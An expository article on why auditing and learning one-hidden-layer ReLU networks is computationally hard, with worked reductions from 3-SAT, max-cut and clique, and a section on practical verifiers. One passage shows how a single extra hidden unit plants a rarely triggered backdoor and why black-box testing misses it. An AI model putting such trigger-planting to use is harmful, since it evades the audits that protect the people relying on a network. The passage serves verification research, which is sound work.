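# Learning and auditing one-hidden-layer neural networks: what is computationally hard and what is not

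## One-hidden-layer networks and the questions an audit asks

A one-hidden-layer neural network takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, replaces every negative sum with zero, and adds up the results using a second set of weights. It is the simplest neural network that can do more than a linear formula can, and theorists use it to study which tasks involving neural networks a computer can do quickly. Auditing such a network means deciding whether it has some stated property, and two kinds of theorem suggest this can be hard. Checking from the weights that every input gives an acceptable output is NP-hard, and learning to predict the network's outputs from random examples is as hard as lattice problems that cryptographers rely on. How much these results limit an auditor depends on what the auditor has access to, and the terms used to state them are easy to misread.

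Written out, the network is

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖ ReLU(wₖ·x + bₖ).

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each wⱼ is a list of d weights, wⱼ·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and bⱼ is a constant called the bias. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. Each term is a hidden unit, and the number of units, k, is the width. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, study this class and let k grow polynomially in d.

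### Two networks worked by hand

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

At the input (3, 2) the units produce 1, 2 and 0, so the output is 3. At (−1, −4) they produce 3, 0 and 4, so the output is 3 + 0 − 4 = −1. Both times the output is the larger of the two inputs, and this is true for every input. A unit switches on where its weighted sum crosses zero, which is a line with two inputs and a hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension d − 1, with d inputs. The unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂) switches on across the diagonal x₁ = x₂, and the other two switch on across the line x₂ = 0, in opposite directions. These two lines cut the plane into four pieces. Within each piece the network is linear, because every unit is either off and adds nothing, or on and adds a linear formula. Where x₁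 > x₂ > 0, the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. Where x₁ > x₂ and x₂ is negative, it is (x₁ − x₂) − (−x₂) = x₁. Where x₁ < x₂, the first unit is off and the output is x₂. The output doesn't bend at the line x₂ = 0, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every number z.

Bollig then keeps the layout and changes the weights. The new hidden units apply ReLU to 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂, to −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂ and to 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂; the output weights are 0.24, 0.84 and 0.97, and the output layer adds 0.07. What this network computes is less clear. Bollig lists its output as 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93). Anyone who saw only those values would guess that the network roughly computes the maximum. But at (−3, −2) all three hidden units output 0, so the network outputs 0.07, while the maximum is −2. An auditor who has the weights can discover the problem without finding that point. The output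 weights are all positive and no hidden unit's output is ever negative, so the network's output can never fall below 0.07. An auditor who received only examples with positive inputs could not learn this from them, however many there were.

### Access and questions

The auditor of that second network might have random examples (input-output pairs whose inputs the auditor did not choose), the ability to query the network on chosen inputs, or the network's weights. An auditor with the weights can also make queries, because the weights are enough to compute the output on any input. But the auditor can't tell from the weights alone which inputs are typical, because that depends on where the network is used.

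An auditor who can choose the inputs can sometimes learn a function much faster than one who sees only random examples. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates this with functions of n yes-or-no inputs that depend on only k of them. No known method learns these functions from random examples over an arbitrary distribution faster than brute force, which takes about nᵏ steps. With queries, the auditor can take two inputs that give different outputs and binary search over the coordinates where they differ to find one that affects the output. The number of steps then falls to a polynomial in n and 2ᵏ.

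Policy writers usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they use "grey-box" inconsistently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it means a limited view of the internals, such as hidden activations. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means logs, prompts and records of tool use, without the model's internals. An investigator who has only logs is close to the random-examples case. The meaning of "audit" also varies. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues use the word for scrutiny of a whole company, including its governance records and interviews with its staff. For a single small network, a narrower sense is enough, and three questions cover most of what an auditor would want to know.

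One question an audit asks is whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output. The region might be a box of plausible sensor readings, and the forbidden output anything above a threshold. Bollig's examples of properties to check include robustness (small changes to an input do not change the classification), fairness (changing a sensitive feature does not change a loan decision) and equivalence (a small network can safely replace a large one). Such properties can be framed as the same kind of question. For equivalence, if f and g are one-hidden-layer networks, then f − g is also one, with the hidden units of both, and f and g agree everywhere exactly when no input gives f − g a nonzero output.

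Another question is how the network behaves on typical inputs, which an auditor can largely answer by sampling. If the network breaks a rule on a fraction ε of typical inputs, then m independent samples all miss the violations with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. About 4,600 samples with no violations therefore give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, but no number of such samples shows that it is zero. Other relaxed questions also require less than certainty about every input. For instance, *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) studies how to test whether a one-hidden-layer network computes the constant zero function, when the tester need only distinguish networks that do from those that are far from doing so.

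The last question is whether somebody planted a trigger, usually called a backdoor, which is a rare condition under which the network behaves differently. Planting one takes a single extra unit. Adding 50 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 20) to the maximum network changes its output only when the inputs sum to more than 20. If both inputs are independent standard Gaussians, that happens with probability around 10⁻⁴⁵. The auditor does not know in advance where to look or what the bad output would be. Whether a trigger was planted also depends partly on how the network was made, since ordinary training could in principle produce the same unit. *Expanding External Access*, citing earlier work by Casper and colleagues, reports that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors.

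| Audit question | Random examples | Chosen queries | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any input in the region give a forbidden output? | One bad example settles it; clean ones never do | The auditor can hunt for a bad input, but gaps remain between queries | A yes-or-no problem with a definite answer; the issue is the time it takes |
| How does the network behave on typical inputs? | Direct estimate, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows | Same estimate, if the auditor knows what is typical | Same estimate, on the same condition |
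| Did somebody plant a trigger? | Shows only if a triggered input is in the sample | Shows if the auditor hits on the trigger | The trigger is somewhere in the numbers; the issue is recognising it |

### What "hard" means

Complexity theorists measure running time against the size of the input, which for an audit is roughly the number of digits needed to write down the weights and the region. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a fixed power of that size. For an input of size n = 100, a polynomial-time algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while an exponential-time algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

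To show that a problem is hard, theorists use a reduction, which is a fast, answer-preserving translation from a problem they already believe to be hard. Servedio works through one that will be useful twice. It starts from the problem of deciding whether three colours suffice to colour a graph's vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for this. Each vertex becomes a positive example, a string of ones with a single zero at that vertex's position. Each edge becomes a negative example, a string of ones with zeros at its two endpoints. The task is then to find a rule made of three ANDs joined by OR (a three-term DNF formula) that gets every label right. A valid colouring yields such a rule: for each colour, write the AND that demands a one at every vertex *not* of that colour. A vertex's string passes the AND for its own colour. An edge's string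 fails all three, because its endpoints have different colours and so each AND demands a one at one or both of them. The converse also holds, so anyone who could find these rules quickly could also solve the colouring problem quickly.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as finding an assignment that makes a logical formula true, and coNP-hard if it is at least as hard as showing that no such assignment exists. An audit can involve both kinds of problem, because an auditor can show that a network is unsafe by producing one offending input, but needs an argument that covers every input to show that it is safe. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one input and one output is non-zero anywhere, and credits Wurm with an earlier proof that deciding whether a network is zero everywhere is coNP-hard.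 The proof for one input requires networks of unlimited depth. A network with one input and a single hidden layer of k units has at most k kinks, so checking its values at the kinks and its two end slopes is enough to decide whether it is non-zero anywhere.

NP-hardness is a worst-case statement. If a problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm solves *every* instance correctly unless P = NP, which most theorists disbelieve but nobody has ruled out. Most instances may still be easy. A cipher that resists attack for only a few keys is worthless, so cryptographers need average-case hardness, which means that every fast algorithm fails on instances drawn at random from a stated distribution.

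### What "learn" means

The standard definition of learning, called PAC for "probably approximately correct", goes back to Leslie Valiant in 1984. The learner receives random examples of an unknown function f from a known class, with inputs drawn from a distribution D, and must output a predictor h. With probability at least 1 − δ, h must disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. The original definition allows any D, while later variants fix it, for example as a Gaussian. For networks with numerical outputs, theorists replace the rate of disagreement with the average squared error. Li and colleagues also consider weak learning, a much weaker requirement under which this error must only be lower than that of the best constant guess by an amount that shrinks no faster than 1/poly(d).

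A proper learner must return a function of the same form as those in the class it is learning, so a proper learner of one-hidden-layer networks must return a one-hidden-layer network. An improper learner may return any predictor that is quick to evaluate. The colouring reduction shows that properly learning three-term DNF formulas is hard unless randomised algorithms can solve NP problems quickly. An improper learner can do it in polynomial time, because any such formula can be rewritten as an AND of many small ORs, each with one condition from each of the three terms. The learner starts with every possible small OR and removes those that a positive example contradicts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that the larger class makes the search easy but requires more examples.

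This distinction matters to an auditor because an improper learner may predict a network's outputs on typical inputs well enough, but it need not supply any hidden units to inspect. Servedio explains that NP-hardness generally supports hardness results for learners whose output must take a particular form, while hardness results for all efficient predictors need average-case assumptions.

### Counting layers

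Papers count depth differently, so it is safest to check how many *hidden* layers a result concerns before comparing it with another. Bollig counts the maximum network as two layers, one of hidden units and one for the output, and notes that a drawing of it shows three because the drawing includes the inputs. Zhao's "depth-two" networks likewise have one layer of hidden units and an output unit. Other authors write "depth-2" for two hidden layers. Li and colleagues count only hidden layers, so a single neuron is a network with none. Before the 2024 paper by Li and colleagues, theorists had cryptographic evidence that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs, but the case of one hidden layer was open. A reader who mixed up the conventions would have thought that case was already settled.

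### The inference from shallow to deep

Hardness results for one-hidden-layer networks can extend to deeper networks. An extra layer can pass a number along unchanged, by the identity z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), so every one-hidden-layer network can be rewritten as a deeper one. A fast procedure that verified every deep network would therefore also verify every shallow one, so if verifying shallow networks is hard, verifying deep ones is too. The same argument applies to improper learning but not to proper learning. The DNF formulas, for example, are hard to learn properly but belong to a larger class that is easy to learn properly.

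Several authors draw general conclusions about AI safety from worst-case hardness. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete (among the hardest problems in the class coNP) and that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. Yao proposes limiting capability to what can be verified, accepting a risk that verification cannot rule out, or inventing a different kind of method. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) claims that no verifier can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. Großmann (2026) is more guarded in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He grants that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify, but holds that worst-case analysis is the right standard for a general guarantee, since such a guarantee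 must also cover rare and difficult cases.

In its strongest form, the inference is that because worst-case audits of one-hidden-layer networks are intractable, and every class of networks rich enough to be useful contains these networks, no useful class can be audited in the worst case. Refuting it would require a useful class of networks and a polynomial-time procedure that gives the right answer on every network in the class.

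## Checking every input from the weights: why it is NP-hard

That inference assumes that nobody can efficiently audit every one-hidden-layer network. The proof is short enough to work through by hand when the auditor has the weights and asks whether any input in a region gives a forbidden output. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) translate each instance of 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a one-hidden-layer network with a single output. The network can reach a particular output exactly when the instance has a solution, so a fast audit method would also solve 3-SAT fast.

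A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Every problem in NP (the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly) translates into 3-SAT, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving it.

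### From a formula to a network

We start with a formula that has n variables and m clauses, with three different variables in each clause. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the region to audit is the unit cube, where every input is between 0 and 1. The cube also contains input values such as 0.4, which mean neither true nor false. Linear conditions on the inputs can't restrict the region to the corners alone, so we have to build the preference for corners into the network itself.

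It does this with two hidden units per variable, ReLU(½ − xᵢ) and ReLU(xᵢ − ½). Their sum is |xᵢ − ½|, the distance from xᵢ to ½. When xᵢ is between 0 and 1, this distance is at most ½, and it equals ½ only at 0 and 1. The sum of the distances over all n variables therefore reaches n/2 only at the corners of the cube.

Each clause then gets one more hidden unit, whose value is a penalty that the output layer subtracts. For the clause (x₁ or x₂ or x₃), the unit is ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃). At a corner, the penalty is 1 if all three variables are false and 0 otherwise. If the clause negates a variable x, 1 − x replaces x in the formula. The network has 2n + m hidden units and computes the sum of the distances minus the sum of the penalties.

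The auditor asks whether the output can reach n/2. The distances add up to at most n/2 and the penalties can only lower the total, so the output is n/2 only at a corner where every penalty is zero. Such a corner is an assignment that makes every clause true.

### A network with eight hidden units

Consider the formula (x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₃). The first penalty is ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)), which simplifies to ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂). The second simplifies to ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃). With three variables and two clauses the network has 2·3 + 2 = 8 hidden units, and it computes

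f(x) = |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½| − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

The threshold is 3/2 = 1.5. Two corners and two fractional inputs show how the parts interact:

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | Sum of distances | First penalty | Second penalty | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (½, 0, 1) | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0.5 |
| (½, 0, ½) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

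The assignment (0, 1, 0) satisfies both clauses. The assignment (0, 0, 1) violates the first, which lowers the output by 1. The last two rows use fractional values to reduce the penalty. Raising x₁ from 0 to ½ halves the penalty but lowers the sum of distances by the same amount. At (½, 0, ½), both penalties are zero, but the output is still 0.5.

This trade-off holds for every such network. Let δᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, so that the distances to ½ add up to n/2 minus the sum of the δᵢ. Suppose the corner nearest x violates a clause. The clause's penalty is 1 at that corner, and moving from the corner to x lowers it by at most the sum of the δᵢ for the clause's three variables. The same move lowers the sum of distances by the sum of all the δᵢ, which is at least as much, so the output at x is at most n/2 − 1. If no assignment satisfies the formula, this bound applies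 to every point of the cube, and no input brings the output close to the threshold.

The smallest unsatisfiable formula of this kind has three variables and all eight clauses that can be formed by choosing which variables to negate. Every assignment violates exactly one clause. The corresponding network has 14 hidden units, outputs 0.5 at all eight corners of the cube, and never outputs more than 0.5 anywhere in it. An auditor can confirm this by checking the eight corners, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ corners to check.

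The problem is hard even when the weights are simple. In this construction every weight is −1, 0 or 1, every bias lies between −2 and 1, and no hidden unit depends on more than three inputs. For deeper networks, Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed negative value or a fixed positive value, whatever those two values are. In the one-hidden-layer construction, the hardness comes from clause units that combine several inputs. If each hidden unit depended on only one input, an auditor could maximise a single output over a box by treating each input separately. But Sälzer and Lange prove that with many outputs the problem is NP-hard even under that restriction, because the auditor's conditions on the outputs can replace the clause units.

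### How the result reached one hidden layer and one output

Katz and colleagues published the first proof in 2017 with Reluplex, an early verifier they built. They argued that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. Sälzer and Lange accepted the conclusion but found errors in both halves of the argument.

In the hardness half, Katz and colleagues also started from 3-SAT, and they used the sum ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), with a small ε, to force each input towards 0 or 1. They claimed that for x between 0 and 1 this sum stays within [0, ε] only if x is within ε of one of the ends. But every x between 0 and 1 passes this test. At x = 2ε, for example, both units are off and the sum is 0. On the eight-clause formula above, the input (½, ½, ½) would pass and would also count as meeting every clause, since the three terms in each clause add up to 1.5,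 so the translation would report a solution where none exists. Sälzer and Lange use the distance |x − ½| instead. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, the first version of the 2022 article, Sälzer and Lange (2021) report that Katz and colleagues published a different repair in an extended version of their own paper.

The extended version did not correct the other error. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a violating input and running the network on it. This is fast only if the input can be written in a reasonable number of digits, and they did not show that such a violating input always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which hidden units are on and which are off. With those choices fixed, the network is a linear formula, and the remaining question is a linear program (maximising a linear formula under linear constraints),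 which can be solved in polynomial time. In the eight-unit example, the choices that match (0, 1, 0) make the output ½ − x₁ + x₂ − x₃. On the part of the cube where those choices hold, the maximum output is 1.5, at (0, 1, 0).

If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimum, it has one whose length is polynomial in the size of the program. The 2022 article could therefore also supply the missing bound, that if a violating input exists, a short one exists. In this argument, the difficulty lies in choosing whether each hidden unit is on or off. Eight units allow up to 256 lists of these choices, and each further unit doubles that maximum. If the number of hidden units is bounded by a constant, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

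Earlier results had also needed larger networks, according to *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024). The proof by Katz and colleagues covered networks with one hidden layer but required more outputs than inputs. In 2018, Weng and colleagues proved hardness for a single output, but with no limit on the number of hidden layers. Sälzer and Lange then proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

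Their construction still depends on the walls of the cube. Outside it the distances |xᵢ − ½| keep growing, and the eight-unit network outputs 2.5 at (0, 2, 0), so an output above 1.5 no longer has to mean anything about the formula. Froese and colleagues remove this dependence by starting from a problem about graphs. Each edge of a graph has a whole-number weight, possibly negative, and the question is whether one can divide the vertices into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, and translate it into a network with one input per vertex and two hidden units per edge:

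φ(x) = the sum over all edges {i, j} of wᵢⱼ (ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)),

which is the sum of wᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is exactly the weight of the edges between them.

Even at a fractional input, the output can be positive only if some division of the vertices has positive weight. Take three vertices with weights w₁₂ = 2, w₂₃ = −1 and w₁₃ = −3. The division that separates vertex 2 from the others has weight 2 − 1 = 1, which equals φ(0, 1, 0). At the fractional input (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), the output is 1.4 − 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.1. In the band from 0.2 to 0.5, vertices 2 and 3 lie above and vertex 1 lies below, a division of weight 2 − 3 = −1. In the band from 0.5 to 0.9, only vertex 2 lies above, a division of weight 1. Multiplying each weight by the height of its band and adding the results gives the same output, 0.3·(−1) + 0.4·1 = 0.1. The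 output at every other input breaks down in the same way, into division weights multiplied by heights that are never negative.

The network has no biases, so halving all the inputs halves the output. If φ is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. This lets Froese and colleagues move the origin to any point z inside the region the auditor is checking and add any threshold t to the output. The network φ(x − z) + t exceeds t somewhere in the region exactly when φ is positive somewhere. Confirming that the output never exceeds t is thus coNP-hard for every threshold and for every region that contains an open set, as any ball or box does. The problem is still coNP-hard when the auditor checks only a tiny ball around one input, which is the usual way to check robustness.

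Sälzer and Lange settled the case of one hidden layer and one output for the unit cube three years before the 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues, which describes the case as previously open and does not cite them. Sälzer and Lange ask whether the network can reach a value, so their result is about NP-hardness. Froese and colleagues ask whether the network always stays at or below one, so theirs is about coNP-hardness, but an answer to either question settles the other. The 2024 paper's main advance was to show that the hardness does not depend on the region or the threshold. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two of the 2024 paper's three authors, lists Sälzer and Lange among the known hardness results.

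| Result | Hidden layers | Outputs | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, 2017, repaired later | One | More than the number of inputs | Unit cube |
| Weng and colleagues, 2018 | No limit | One | Specified along with the network |
| Sälzer and Lange, 2021 | One | One | Unit cube |
| Froese and colleagues, 2024 | One | One | Any that contains an open set |

The 2024 result has a precedent in control theory, which the paper acknowledges. It concerns zonotopes, which are shapes made by adding line segments together. Two segments, for example, can add up to a parallelogram. In a network without biases whose output weights are all 1 or −1, each hidden unit gives a segment from the origin to its weight list wⱼ. The segments of the units with output weight 1 add up to one zonotope, and those of the units with output weight −1 add up to another. The network has a positive output somewhere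 exactly when the first zonotope does not lie inside the second. For the maximum network from the previous section, the segments to (1, −1) and (0, 1) span a parallelogram, while the remaining unit gives a single segment. A parallelogram can't lie inside a segment, so the network must be positive somewhere. Kulmburg and Althoff proved in 2021 that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is coNP-hard, which implies that the network question is hard too.

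If P ≠ NP, these results imply that no polynomial-time audit exists. The conclusion does not require the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how long 3-SAT takes.

### What each side can show a reviewer

An auditor who claims that the eight-unit network can reach 1.5 only has to give a reviewer the input (0, 1, 0). The reviewer can confirm the claim by running the network once, without trusting the auditor or knowing how the input was found. Such an input is a certificate, meaning evidence that anybody can check quickly, and Sälzer and Lange's bound on its length means that every violation has one. For networks without biases, Froese and colleagues instead use a list of d − 1 hidden units as the certificate, where d is the number of inputs. The boundaries at which these units switch on meet in a line, and the reviewer computes this line and evaluates the network along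 it.

The opposite claim is harder to support. Suppose the auditor reports that a network built from a formula with 100 variables never reaches 50. A complete list of corner values would prove it, but the list would be too long for anyone to read. That particular network may have a shorter proof, and some networks have very short ones, like the proof in the previous section that an output never falls below 0.07. But nobody knows of a kind of proof that is short for every safe network. If one existed, and a reviewer could always check it in polynomial time, then a coNP-hard problem would belong to NP. NP and coNP would then be equal, which most theorists do not believe.

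Anyone judging an audit should therefore treat its two possible outcomes differently. Confirming a reported violation takes one evaluation of the network. A report of safety is only as reliable as the argument supporting it, and in the worst case checking that argument may take as long as repeating the whole audit.

The same division applies to many properties besides thresholds. Bollig defines a logic for linear conditions on the inputs and outputs of one or more ReLU networks, which can be combined with "and" and "or". Deciding whether any inputs meet such a condition is NP-complete, and deciding whether none do is coNP-complete. Fairness, robustness and equivalence all take the second form, so in this coarse sense they are no harder to audit than a threshold. Bollig's result does not cover questions that alternate between "for every" and "there is", such as whether a network can produce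 every possible combination of outputs. Froese and colleagues show that this question is NP-complete for networks with a single output, but they leave open whether it is in NP for networks with more.

### Why accepting some error does not help

Estimating the maximum to within a factor of two, or even a thousand, is no easier than finding it exactly. If we lower the output of the network built from a 3-SAT formula by n/2 − 1, its maximum over the cube is exactly 1 when some assignment satisfies the formula and at most 0 when none does. An estimate that is correct to within any factor must be positive in the first case and cannot be positive in the second, so it shows whether the formula has a solution. The shifted maximum is 1 for the two-clause formula above and 0 for the eight-clause formula. The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues credits the 2024 work with showing that approximating the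 maximum within any factor is NP-hard, and studies how the required computation grows with the number of inputs.

Approximation within a factor is a strict requirement when the true value may be zero, but the problem stays hard even if the auditor allows an absolute error of 0.1 instead. The values in the two cases differ by 1, so an estimate with any error below one half can tell them apart. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 widens the gap to 1,000, and then any error below 500 is small enough.

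An auditor could more reasonably ask for an error that is small compared with the network's whole range of outputs. The gap of one point doesn't rule this out, because the range grows with the size of the formula. But the PCP theorem, a 1990s result about the limits of approximation, implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment breaks at least a fixed fraction of the clauses, even if no variable appears in more than a fixed number of clauses. For such formulas, the gap between the two maxima grows in proportion to the range, so it is also NP-hard in general to estimate the maximum to within some small fixed percentage of the range. This argument doesn't rule out coarser estimates.

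The audit does become easy if the auditor accepts that a few inputs may go wrong. Suppose a formula with 20 variables has exactly one satisfying assignment. The network outputs 10 at the corner of the cube that represents this assignment, and its output exceeds 9 only at inputs whose coordinates differ from that corner's by less than 1 in total. These inputs fill less than one part in 2 × 10¹⁸ of the cube. An auditor who samples the cube uniformly will almost certainly see no output above 9 and can correctly report that such outputs are extremely rare, but deciding whether any exist is NP-hard.

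Auditors also use the Lipschitz constant to find a safety margin. This constant is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If the constant is L, then moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L·r, so one evaluation bounds the output over a whole ball of inputs. For a ReLU network, the constant is the steepest slope among its linear pieces. The maximum network has slope 1 on every piece, so its constant is 1 in Euclidean distance. Adding up the slopes of the three hidden units, as if they could never cancel, gives a quick upper bound of √2 + 1 + 1, or about 3.4.

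Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard with one hidden layer. Virmaux and Scaman proved this in 2018 for ordinary distance, and the 2026 paper extends it to all Lₚ distances, including the largest change in any single input. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. Froese and colleagues build a network from T = k + k(k − 1)/2 functions, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours. Each function is a row of narrow spikes, and all T functions can be positive at the same input only if such vertices exist. An additional input shifts all the spikes together, so that their slopes add up. The Lipschitz constant is then at least 8T² if the vertices exist and at most 8T² − 8 if they do not. With three colours, T is 6 and the two bounds are 288 and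 280.

These values differ by less than 3 per cent, so the theorem does not rule out an efficient audit that tolerates an error of 5 per cent. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the constant within any factor is hard, but their proof requires at least two hidden layers. They pass the output of a hard one-hidden-layer network through one more ReLU, which replaces every negative output with zero. The Lipschitz constant is then 0 if the result is zero everywhere and positive otherwise, so an estimate within any factor separates the two cases. The same method cannot work with one hidden layer, because the 2024 paper gives a polynomial-time test for whether such a network is zero everywhere.

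Even so, a good estimate of the Lipschitz constant would not always be enough to decide whether a network stays below its threshold throughout a ball. A small constant can prove that it does, but a large constant doesn't prove that the network reaches the threshold, because the steep piece may lie outside the ball or slope away from the threshold. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can decide the question for every network.

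## Running a verifier: enumeration, bounding and search

Given enough time, an auditor who has the weights can always determine whether the network's output exceeds a threshold. A one-hidden-layer network consists of finitely many linear pieces, and a linear program can find the highest output on each piece. But there can be very many pieces. The simplest exact method checks all of them, while practical verifiers try to rule out many at once.

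### Checking every region

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the output ever exceeds a threshold inside a box of inputs. Exact enumeration takes four steps:

1. List the regions into which the hidden units' switching surfaces cut the input space. The auditor can start with the whole space and add the surfaces one at a time, dividing every region that the new surface crosses.
2. In each region, record which units are on and add up their contributions. This gives the linear formula that the network computes there.
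3. Solve a linear program that maximises this formula over the part of the region inside the box.
4. Compare the maximum with the threshold. If it is higher, the linear program also supplies an input that breaks the rule. If no region's maximum is higher, the property holds for every input in the box.

The maximum network from the first section has four regions. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the four linear programs give maxima of 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the output never exceeds 1 in this box.

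With k hidden units and d inputs, there are at most 1 + k + C(k, 2) + … + C(k, d) regions, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of k. For 50 units and 3 inputs, the sum is 1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876. A laptop could get through that many small linear programs in well under a minute, but the count climbs steeply with the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Most regions 50 hidden units can create | Time at one millisecond per region |
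|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20,876 | 21 seconds |
| 5 | 2,369,936 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 155 days |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3,600 years |
| 50 or more | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36,000 years |

The bottom row is 2⁵⁰ because k units allow at most 2ᵏ on-off patterns, however many inputs there are. A network with ten hidden units and a thousand inputs has at most 1,024 regions. Enumeration is therefore a sensible way to audit a network with very few units or very few inputs.

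### Why few inputs do not help more

For a fixed number of inputs d, the region count grows roughly like kᵈ, a polynomial in k whose exponent rises with d. With ten inputs, doubling the number of hidden units in a large network multiplies the work by about a thousand. An auditor would much prefer an algorithm that is fixed-parameter tractable in d, meaning its running time is a function of d times a fixed polynomial in the size of the network. The function of d might be enormous, but if the polynomial were cubic, doubling the network's size would multiply the time by eight, whatever the value of d.

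Froese and colleagues (2026) gave strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. They proved that deciding whether a one-hidden-layer network is positive anywhere is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of inputs. W[1] is the class of problems, each with a parameter, that can be translated into the question of whether setting exactly k of a logical circuit's inputs to 1 can make it output 1. The circuit must have bounded depth, and no path from input to output may pass through more than one gate with three or more inputs. The translation must also keep k below some function of the original parameter. A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] translates into it with the new parameter bounded in the same way. A fixed-parameter algorithm for one W[1]-hard problem would therefore yield one for every problem in W[1], which most theorists think is impossible.

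The proof starts from multicoloured clique, the problem of finding k mutually joined vertices, one of each colour, in a graph. This problem is W[1]-hard and also underlies the previous section's result on the Lipschitz constant. The network gets one input per colour, whose value identifies a vertex. Froese and colleagues number the vertices so that no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13.

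One example graph has two red vertices numbered 1 and 2, a green vertex numbered 4, and two blue vertices numbered 8 and 13. Its edges join 1 to 4, 4 to 8, 1 to 8 and 2 to 13. For each vertex, three hidden units produce a narrow spike of height 1 where the input for the vertex's colour equals its number. For each edge, three more units produce a spike where the inputs for its endpoints' colours add up to the endpoints' total, which is 5 for the edge from 1 to 4. The five vertices and four edges give the network 27 hidden units in total.

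At the input (1, 4, 8), each of the three vertex spikes contributes 1. The pairwise sums are 5, 12 and 9, which all belong to edges and contribute 1 each, so the total is 6. At (2, 4, 8), the sums are 6, 12 and 10. Only 12 belongs to an edge, so the total is 4. An output of 6 means that the three vertices form a clique. If the graph has no such clique, at least one spike is missing at every input, including fractional ones, and the output cannot exceed 5. Subtracting 5 from the output therefore gives a network that is positive somewhere exactly when the graph contains a multicoloured clique.

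This network has three inputs, one for each colour, however many vertices the graph has. In the 3-SAT construction, the number of inputs grows with the formula, so that proof leaves open whether networks with few inputs might be easy to verify. With the clique construction, a fixed-parameter algorithm for the network would also give one for finding cliques.

The same argument shows that deciding whether one zonotope fails to lie inside another is W[1]-hard in the dimension. Zonotopes are shapes made by adding line segments, and they correspond to networks without biases. Froese and colleagues remove the biases by adding one more input, y, and multiplying each hidden bias by it. They multiply the output bias by |y|, so that negative values of y cannot create positive outputs that the original network lacked. They also argued that enumeration is essentially the fastest possible method. That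 claim assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which an OpenAI model refuted in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The W[1]-hardness proof does not use the hypothesis.

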